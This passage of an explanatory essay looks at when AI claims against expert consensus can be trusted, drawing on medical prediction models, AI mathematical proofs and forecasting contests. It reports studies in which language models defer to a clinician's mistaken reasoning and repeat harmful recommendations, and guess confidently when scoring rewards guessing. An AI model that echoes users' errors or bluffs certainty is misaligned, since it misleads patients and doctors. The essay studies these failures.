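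Once the results are in, it hardly matters that the idea came from an AI. If the drug doesn't block the enzyme, the proposed mechanism is wrong no matter how good the AI's record is, though the drug might still work in some other way. If the AI's account also implies that only patients with high levels of the enzyme will benefit, and a trial confirms this, the specialists have a reason to change their minds that they can examine themselves.

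Before anyone has done the tests, a fluent explanation is weak evidence. Pesapane and Sardanelli warn that an AI's stated reasons may be readable but made up after the fact, so they may reveal little about how it reached its conclusion. The specialists can ask the AI separately to explain why the drug would fail. If that explanation is just as convincing, the first gives them little reason to change their minds.

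## What makes an AI confidently wrong?

Knowing where an AI's training data came from, or what a user told it before it answered, often helps people find out why it might be wrong, even if they don't follow its reasoning.

### Patients who survived because doctors worried

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one program learned from past records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, but asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was very effective.

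Suppose that 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and that 20% of such patients die without intensive care and 5% die with it. Doctors send 900 of them to intensive care, where 45 die. Of the other 100, 20 die, for a total of 65 deaths, or 6.5%. If 11% of the patients without asthma die, a model trained on these records will learn that asthma lowers the risk of death. A hospital that relied on the model and kept all 1,000 out of intensive care would have 200 deaths instead of 65.

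Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem. The death rate among those with asthma would again be about 6.5%, so the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. The model would still be wrong about which patients can do without the usual care, because its forecasts describe what happens to patients who receive it.

Investigators can expose this kind of error by checking what care the patients behind a surprising pattern received, and then what happened to patients who didn't receive it. In the example, 20 of the 100 patients who went without that care died. That figure may still be too low, because doctors would probably have kept the mildest cases out of intensive care.

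It also helps if people can see what a model has learned. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, they gave the patient who died a higher risk 86% of the time on one set of records. Logistic regression, a much simpler formula, did so 77% of the time. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma error, but they couldn't tell what other errors of this kind the networks contained. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, when pregnant women had done well only because doctors treated them aggressively.

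Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the same project's data. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it too learned that asthma lowers the risk. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. An expert who sees such a pattern can delete it or reverse it by hand.

### Following the doctors' lead

A model can also learn a shortcut, a clue that works in its training data but doesn't help with the intended task. In 2018 the US company Epic Systems released software that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. A patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who didn't only 63% of the time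 (guessing would achieve 50%). This was much worse than Epic had reported. One reason was that Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which a researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* calls imprecise.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found a more serious problem when they took the timing of the scores into account. They examined 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis:

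| Scores counted | Sepsis patient scored higher | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 87% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 62% | 8% |
| Only before doctors began to test or treat for it | 47% | 5% |

In the last row, a patient flagged by the model was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random. The model counted antibiotics as a sign of risk, and doctors had usually started testing or treating before the patient met the definition. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the data reflected the doctors' own suspicions. Some of the drop may instead be because early scores rest on less information. But most of the software's apparent accuracy seems to have come from agreeing with doctors who already suspected sepsis, and its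 alerts about patients no doctor was worried about were almost useless.

Epic's second version is much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Patients with sepsis scored higher than patients without it 82% to 92% of the time. Counting only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis lowered this by just one to three percentage points. But the results still varied between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, although each had adjusted the model to its own patients. Between 74% and 87% of the alarms at these levels were false.

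Conditions can also differ from one patient to the next. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied software that sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. Its maker expected about 167 cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the elevated category. The researchers found 136 per 1,000 among women with no previous breast surgery and no metal clip from an earlier biopsy. Among women who had either, they found about 50, even though cancer was just as common in these women overall. Radiologists see the same "elevated" label for both groups. Scars and clips can look suspicious, and developers had mostly validated such systems without considering them.

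Hospitals can detect these failures by testing a model on their own patients before relying on it. They should report results for unusual patient groups separately and count only predictions made before doctors acted.

### When guessing pays

Language models often give a definite answer when they should admit that they don't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

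Part of the explanation is statistical. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

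Suppose two models each get 100 questions and answer 60 correctly without guessing. One outputs "I don't know" for the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64. The second model ranks higher, although it also gave 36 confident false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects to score

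p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

if it answers and 0 if it doesn't, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper misprints this as two). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Under this rule, the guesser in the example would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the model that admits ignorance would still score 60.

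The argument shows that developers who train for high test scores have a reason to produce models that guess, but not how many of a model's errors come from this. It fits Moore's finding that language models are most overconfident on hard tests, and it explains one way an AI can contradict a whole field. If specialists agree that nobody yet knows the right dose of a new drug for children, a model that has learned to guess may still give a number.

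You can often expose a guess by asking the same question in several separate conversations, as the three birthdays show. You can also state a penalty for wrong answers and see whether the model withdraws its claim. Neither method will catch a mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

### Answers that follow the user

Developers also train language models on ratings of their answers, from people or from other models. If raters can't spot an error, a persuasive wrong answer scores as well as a correct one, and training may make the model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Kalai and colleagues note that some tests use language models as graders, which may accept a bluff. Even a program that checks formal proofs can approve a valid proof of a statement other than the intended one.

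One way to please a rater is to agree with them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a doctor's opinion influences a model's answer. The study used 61 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis. The reasoning came either from an expert who had listed the correct diagnosis or from a fictitious clinician who had missed it and recommended some harmful steps.

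With the expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, partly because they could copy it from the expert's list. With the misleading reasoning, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 29.8 points, while one version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. Some models did better when they reasoned for longer. GPT-5, for example, lost 10.4 points without longer reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 with it.

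The models repeated the harmful advice more often than the wrong diagnoses. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the recommendations that expert raters thought could lead to a patient's death, and the version of GPT-5 that reasoned longest repeated 26%. A doctor who asks for a second opinion in this way may get their own mistake back and take it for independent confirmation.

The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused this. A model can also reasonably give some weight to a doctor's view, since doctors are often right. But the result matters when people hear that an AI has rejected an expert consensus, because the chatbot's answer may mostly repeat doubts that the user explained before asking.

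The obvious check is to ask the question without giving an opinion, and then again as if you held the opposite view. If the model's conclusion changes with yours, that conclusion is weak evidence. Lopez and colleagues also ran each case 20 times and kept only the harmful recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. With this filter, the share of potentially fatal advice that the models repeated fell from 32% to 5%. Telling a model that the clinician was unsure also helped.

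### The best of 10,000 candidates

An AI can search far more possibilities than a person can, and this makes its most impressive findings less reliable than they look. Suppose a system searches hospital records for old drugs that might work against new diseases. It tests 10,000 combinations of a drug and a disease, of which 20 really work. Its standard is strict, so a useless drug passes only once in 1,000 times, and a drug that works passes one time in five. The result is

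- 20 × 0.2 = 4 correct discoveries
- 9,980 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false ones.

About 71% of the 14 reported discoveries are false, although each is reported with the true statement that a useless drug would look this good only once in 1,000 times. The four drugs that work will probably also look better than they are, because most drugs this good needed some luck to pass. Specialists who dismissed all 14 without examining them would be right in ten cases.

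People can produce the same effect without any search by the AI. If a chatbot gives the standard answer 98% of the time and 5,000 people ask it the same question, about 100 will get a different answer. People are most likely to share those answers.

Someone who hears of a striking finding should therefore ask how many candidates the AI considered, and whether anyone has tested the finding on data the search didn't use. Suppose researchers retest the 14 drugs on new patients, with a test that 90% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones pass. On average, about 3.6 working drugs and 0.5 useless ones will pass, so nearly nine in ten of the drugs that pass will work.

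### When eight models agree

Asking several AI systems may protect against the mistakes of one less than their number suggests. Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* with 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Up to eight language models from different families reviewed the papers, and the researchers compared their reviews with the original human ones. A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as the humans' scores agreed with each other, but all eight models together scored the papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

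The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the human reviewers' errors. If one model is worth one human reviewer, and human errors are independent, the formula for correlated estimates implies a correlation of roughly 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors. At that level, eight models provide about as much information as three independent ones. Even combined, the eight reviews left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

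Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores. In another part of the study, nine AI systems each decided whether to accept a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews, compared with 5.8% after reading human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied choice of models, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

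These figures measure agreement with people, who may have been wrong about the papers. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out problems that only the models noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Both results can be true, because a model can write better reviews than most people and still make the same mistakes as other models.

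How much a second model adds also depends on the task. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. But the seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the combined list may also have contained many wrong objections.

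Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have produced a match only a third of the time.

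Eight chatbots that all reject what specialists believe may be making the same mistake, so their agreement should count for less than eight independent opinions. One way to check is to give the same models similar questions with known answers and count how often they all make the same mistake. A measurement, or the opinion of a person who hasn't seen the models' answers, is likely to add more evidence than a ninth model.

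### Errors where experts agree

Some of these causes make an AI more likely to be wrong where experts agree. The pneumonia model is the clearest case, because a danger looks safer in the records when more doctors agree on it and act on it. In the example with 1,000 asthma patients, if doctors had disagreed about the danger and sent only half of them to intensive care, 125 (12.5%) would have died, and the model would have learned correctly that asthma raises the risk above 11%. It learns that asthma lowers the risk only if doctors send more than 60% of these patients to intensive care.

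Selection has a similar effect if people want surprising results. A finding that contradicts a strong consensus is more surprising than one that settles an open question, so it is more likely to attract attention. It is also less likely to be true, because strong consensuses are rarely wrong.

Guessing should be less of a problem where experts agree, since textbooks and articles repeat established facts often. The exception is a small specialty whose members agree on something that few of them have written down. Errors that many models share may come from the experts' own writings, in which case the AI will wrongly agree with the experts. An AI that goes along with the user can wrongly contradict the experts or wrongly agree with them, depending on who asks.

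These causes partly apply to experts too. Doctors also learn from patients whom other doctors have already treated, and journals also prefer striking results. Kalai and colleagues point out that most human exams also reward guessing, though some deduct points for wrong answers, and that people learn outside school that admitting uncertainty can help them. King and Worthington cite research in which human reviewers often disagreed with one another, missed major errors and resisted unorthodox findings.

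Showing that one of these causes could have misled the AI is therefore not enough. The same cause may have misled the experts, unless they know something that protects them from it. The doctors who treated pneumonia patients with asthma had such knowledge, because they had sent those patients to intensive care themselves.

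## What happens when the AI's claim can be checked?

When people can check an AI's answer directly, they don't need to work out what might have misled it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known algebra problem from 1939. Specialists accepted it within hours, although they did not know how the model had found it.

### Two points that end up in the same place

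The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn the coordinates of a point into new coordinates using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example turns (x, y) into (x + y², y), and a second polynomial map can undo it by subtracting y². But no map can undo squaring a single number, because 3 and −3 both give 9.

A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near a given point, and it is negative if the map also produces a mirror image. For squaring, the determinant is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, where the number line folds back on itself. Near any point where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the whole map, so even points that are far apart go to different places.

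Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted Claude's map on social media on 19 July. It turns (x, y, z) into (P, Q, R). If u stands for 1 + xy, the three formulas are

P = u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, it would be possible to undo this map. But consider two points, both of which have u = 1:

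| | (1, 0, 2) | (0, 6, −142) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1³ × 2 + 0 = 2 | 1³ × (−142) + 6² × 1 × 4 = 2 |
| Q | 0 + 3 × 1 × 1² × 2 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 |
| R | 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 | 0 − 0 − 0 = 0 |

Both go to (2, 6, 0), so nothing can undo the map.

The determinant takes longer to check. It is calculated from the nine rates at which P, Q and R change with x, y and z. At (1, 0, 2), these are 0, 6 and 1 for P, 6, 13 and 3 for Q, and −4, −3 and −1 for R, which gives

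0 × (−13 + 9) − 6 × (−6 + 12) + 1 × (−18 + 52) = −2.

The same calculation done with letters shows that the determinant is −2 at every point, because every term containing x, y or z cancels out. Anyone who knows calculus can do this by hand. Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a determinant for polynomials of this size could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point. All of them have to vanish, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

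A few hours after Alpöge's post, a former student emailed the map to Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen says he was pleasantly surprised and forwarded it to other former students the same day. One of them drew attention to R, which equals x(2 − 3xy − x²z). This factorization gives a second proof that no polynomial map can undo this one, because no formula in an invertible polynomial map can be a product of two such factors. Van den Essen then started from this hint, made the simplest choice at each step, and constructed essentially the same map with elementary algebra.

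Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had a computer check the counterexample by 20 July, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. An infinite family of further counterexamples appeared the same day, and a geometric explanation followed on 23 July, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026).

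Claude's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture settled a question on which experts were divided, and didn't overturn a consensus. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains a conjecture as something that mathematicians believe but haven't proved, but specialists had never been united behind this one. Nearly 30 years before the disproof, van den Essen's *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* gave reasons to think it false. A 2015 book quoted in Harvard's *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* says that people widely believed it for two variables but suspected it was false for more. The two-variable case is still open.

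Attempts to prove the Jacobian conjecture had been much harder to check. Van den Essen mentions many false proofs, several of them published. Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture* records that a mathematician spent about 100 hours checking Carolyn Dean's proof of the two-variable case and announced in 2004 that it was correct, but the proof had a flaw.

### Results too large to try out

OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture contradicted a much more settled opinion. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. With a spacing of 1/5, each such point has 12, because you can go five steps along a row or column, or three steps one way and four the other (3² + 4² = 5²). That makes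 about six pairs per point.

Suitable larger grids do better still, but the number of pairs per point grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs among n points stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) present a shorter version of the proof, which they checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. It shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had to follow the proof because they couldn't have confirmed this by drawing points and counting pairs. If ε were 0.01, this minimum number of pairs per point would double only when *n* became about 10³⁰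 times as large.

According to Scientific American, experts had largely agreed with Erdős and put more effort into proving his conjecture than disproving it. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, gave this as one reason no human had found the counterexample. To find it, a mathematician had to assume Erdős was wrong, spend a lot of time on the problem and know the right branch of number theory.

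Bloom also had good reason to distrust OpenAI's announcements. Live in the Future reports that in October 2025, an OpenAI executive said GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom showed that it had only found solutions already in the literature. Seven months later, he was one of the nine mathematicians who put their names to the checked version of the new proof, which he could do without deciding whether OpenAI had become more trustworthy.

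Other mathematicians soon started building on the result. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an online discussion about the best possible exponent that began the day after OpenAI's announcement. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that a computer had checked a complete version of the proof, according to a mathematician's account reposted by skybrian.

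OpenAI's results on multiplication also contradicted a common expectation. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two *n*-digit numbers take n² small multiplications, or four for 12 × 34. Scientific American describes a trick by Karatsuba that replaces some multiplications with additions. For 12 × 34, it needs only three multiplications: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8 and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. The number of tens is 21 − 3 − 8 = 10, so the answer is 300 + 100 + 8 = 408.

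In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers to about n log n. Henry (2025) says people had long conjectured that this was possible, and Harvey wrote in an October 2026 note that it was also widely believed to be the best possible. That month, Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, both for multiplication and for the Fourier transform, a calculation used in many fast multiplication methods. Seven weeks later, according to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal*, OpenAI had proved that the minimum number of operations for the Fourier transform in the standard model is about n√(log n). A computer has checked the proof.

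Timing tests could not have settled this question because, by Henry's figures, even the 2019 algorithm is faster only for numbers with more than 10³⁸ digits, which no computer could store.

In both cases, experts expected one answer but knew that nobody had proved it. An AI that contradicts a proved theorem is in a much weaker position, because other people have already checked the experts' reasoning. It would have to show where the accepted proof fails.

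### Wrong answers in the answer key

Theoretical physicists can often settle a disagreement by redoing a calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished problems that specialists supplied along with the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numerical and were meant to be hard to guess.

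OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially seemed to get several problems wrong, but when the researchers consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If the researchers had treated the answer key as final, as many medical studies do, they would have counted the specialists' mistakes as Astra's.

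The specialists were right not to adopt an AI's answer without redoing the work, since other systems also contradicted them and were often wrong. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, solved only 21 of the problems with web search. In one problem about a four-dimensional space-time, both GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas from a paper about five dimensions. But rechecking only the disputed answers can't reveal mistakes that Astra and the specialists both made.

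### Where the seeds came from

A question about the past can sometimes be checked just as precisely. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published several elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. The cryptographer Valsorda explains that each curve was made by scrambling a "seed" number with a standard function. This was supposed to show that nobody had picked the curve for a hidden weakness. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which didn't explain how it had chosen them, and some people suspected a backdoor.

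In *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, Schneier reports a rumour that Jerry Solinas of the NSA produced the seeds by scrambling English sentences. Solinas had died, and there was a $12,000 prize for recovering them. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) expected serious people to stop worrying about the seeds once someone found an English phrase that produced them.

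In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had taken less than half an hour to work out where the curves' seeds came from. They came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the clock, not from a sentence. Valsorda, who had announced the prize, reproduced the result.

This finding came from a search, but luck can't explain it the way it might explain a promising drug picked from thousands of candidates. Each seed is 160 binary digits long, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Even if the model had tried a million different generators, each started at every second of 1997, it would have made about 3 × 10¹³ attempts. The chance that any of them would match a given seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁴.

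The match doesn't quite prove that there is no backdoor. Someone could have kept restarting the generator until it produced a curve with a weakness that only the NSA knew about. But they would have had far fewer curves to choose from than if they could have picked any seed, and the weakness would have had to be common enough to turn up among those curves.

### Did the computer check the right statement?

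Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean or Isabelle so a computer can check every step. If the computer accepts the proof, the formal statement almost certainly follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended.

The Jacobian conjecture is easy to misstate in this way. In an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0, the map that turns x into x + x² has determinant 1 + 2x, which is always 1 because 2 equals 0. Yet 0 and 1 both go to 0, so the map has no inverse. Someone who carelessly stated the conjecture for every kind of arithmetic could therefore disprove it in one line, and the computer would correctly accept the proof. Ramos and colleagues avoid this by stating the conjecture only for fields of characteristic zero, which excludes such systems.

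A claim about unit distances becomes trivial if "there is an ε that works for every size" is changed to "for every size there is an ε." A 10 × 10 grid with a spacing of 1 has 180 unit distances, or about 100^1.13, and a 1,000 × 1,000 grid has 1,998,000, or about 1,000,000^1.05. Every such grid of n points larger than 2 × 2 has at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance 1 for some positive ε, but that ε shrinks as the grid grows. Refuting Erdős requires a single ε that works for ever larger sets, and whether one exists was an open question for 80 years.

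A formal statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so specialists can read all of it, along with the definitions it uses. They should also check what the proof assumes. Alexeev's version of the unit distance proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. It helps if the reader didn't write the formal version. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean, so the same misinterpretation of a problem could appear in both the argument and the translation.

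Ordinary questions can be ambiguous too. After their test, Chandra and colleagues found that two of their problems hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, and they check it further as they try to. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. If they did exist, prime numbers would behave very strangely. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians then posted simpler and simpler versions, including a three-page one by Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another version, generally asks an AI for the main ideas of an AI paper instead of reading it directly, then tries to fill in the details himself.

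### Claims that come with nothing to check

Even a mathematical claim may be impossible to check at first. In September 2026, OpenAI told journalists that its model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but it had not yet published the proof, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could only decide how far to trust OpenAI. The company has since released a formal proof, so others can check the claim without relying on its reputation.

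Successes like these are weak evidence of how often an AI is right when nobody can check its answers. A computer can reject a model's wrong proofs before anyone announces them, but a hospital that asks the same model questions nobody can check gets the wrong answers along with the right ones.

Developers also announce their successes more often than their failures. OpenAI said that finding the solutions in *Ten advances* would cost roughly $2,000 at its usual prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, takes this to mean $2,000 per problem and notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. Ten solutions would be a success rate of 50% if OpenAI tried 20 problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000.

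The physics test is better evidence because the researchers also reported the failures. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, so a physicist with a similar, unchecked calculation can reasonably expect it to get the answer right, although its true success rate could be as low as about 89%. But the problems were all well-defined calculations that specialists already knew how to do. Chandra and colleagues say that current systems are much worse at choosing problems to work on, or at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. A score on such calculations is even weaker evidence of whether an AI can diagnose a patient or forecast a war.

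Still, these cases show that an AI can be right when most experts expect the opposite. In May 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that Erdős had been mistaken, but only until specialists checked the proof.

An AI that is right when it gives people something to check can still be wrong when it doesn't. A couple of days after Alpöge's post, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before someone found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found one. Cook could tell this was false because he knew about the map, but on most questions he would have had only Claude's answer to rely on.

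## Can predictions recorded in advance settle who is right?

To register a prediction, a forecaster writes down exactly what they expect to happen and how to score it, with a time stamp, before anyone knows the outcome. Anyone can then check the prediction later. If an AI and the experts both register predictions on enough questions, the results show who tends to be right when they disagree, even if nobody can follow the AI's reasoning.

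Suppose an AI and a health department's epidemiologists disagree about the coming flu season. They could test their forecasts in five steps:

1. Find questions on which the two sides give clearly different probabilities, for example at least 20 percentage points apart.
2. Write down what will count as a "yes", who will decide, and how to score the answers.
3. Collect both sides' probabilities before either has seen the other's, and store them where nobody can change them.
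4. Wait.
5. Score every question, including those that one side would rather forget.

The wording matters because, after an ordinary winter, both sides could claim to have been right about "a bad flu season". They would find it much harder to argue about "more than 500 hospital admissions in any week before 1 March, according to the state's weekly report".

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters most often use the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the average of (o − p)². Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, the AI might give a 0.8 probability of more than 500 admissions in a week, while the epidemiologists give 0.3. If there are more than 500, the AI scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the epidemiologists score (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49.

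Four such questions might turn out like this:

| AI | Experts | Did it happen? | AI's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | No | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| | | Average | 0.125 | 0.285 |

The experts did worse than someone who said 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If you think an event is 70% likely, you can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.3 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

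A low score doesn't always show skill, though. If an event happens in 5% of cases, someone who always predicts that base rate will score 0.0475. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with the base rate and with each other on the same questions. When an AI and the experts answer the same questions, the difference between their scores is more informative than either score alone.

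### How quickly the evidence builds up

Suppose you think the AI wins either 70% of its disagreements with the experts or only 30%. A win for the AI is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, so each win multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7/3. Each loss divides them by the same amount, so only the net lead matters. If the AI leads by six wins, the odds have changed by a factor of

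(7/3)⁶ ≈ 161.

Someone who started by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would now be over 99% sure that the AI is the better judge. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against the AI would now put the odds at about 1.6 to 1 in its favour. If the AI does win 70% of the time, it will take an average of 15 disagreements to build such a lead.

Both hypotheses may be wrong, however. If the AI wins 53 disagreements and loses 47, it also leads by six, and the odds in favour of 70% over 30% are again 161 to 1. But a 50% win rate fits this record almost 500 times as well as a 70% win rate.

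Close contests take much longer to settle. To tell with the same confidence whether a judge wins 55% or 45% of the time, you would need a net lead of about 25, which would take roughly 250 disagreements. The disagreements also have to be fairly independent. Ten questions about admissions in ten neighbouring towns may all depend on the same flu strain, in which case winning all ten is little more evidence than winning one.

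### AI against the best human forecasters

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run contests almost exactly like this since 2024. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform (the Pros) answered 99 questions on topics such as politics, business and science. AI bots answered the same questions, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus combined the Pros' answers into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for ten bots chosen for their results on other questions.

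On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus compares the teams by the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If both teams gave the same probability, the result is zero, so only disagreements affect the total. A negative average means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for six seasons:

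| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros were still slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons, but the difference could easily be chance. If you know only that these two teams disagree, it makes sense to give their forecasts about equal weight. The same isn't true of bots in general, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. The best individual Pros also still beat the best individual bots, taking the top four places.

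The spring results also show why counting wins can be misleading. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions, or about 63 to the bots' 36. By the 7/3 rule, that lead of 27 would make it billions of times more likely that the Pros win 70% of the time than that the bots do. Yet the average scores were almost level, because many of the bots' wins were larger.

This can happen even if the bots' probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the bots give each of 100 unlikely events a 5% chance, the Pros give each 3%, and five of the events happen. The Pros win on the 95 events that don't happen, by about 2 points each, for a total of 198. The bots win on the five that do, by 51 points each, for a total of 255.

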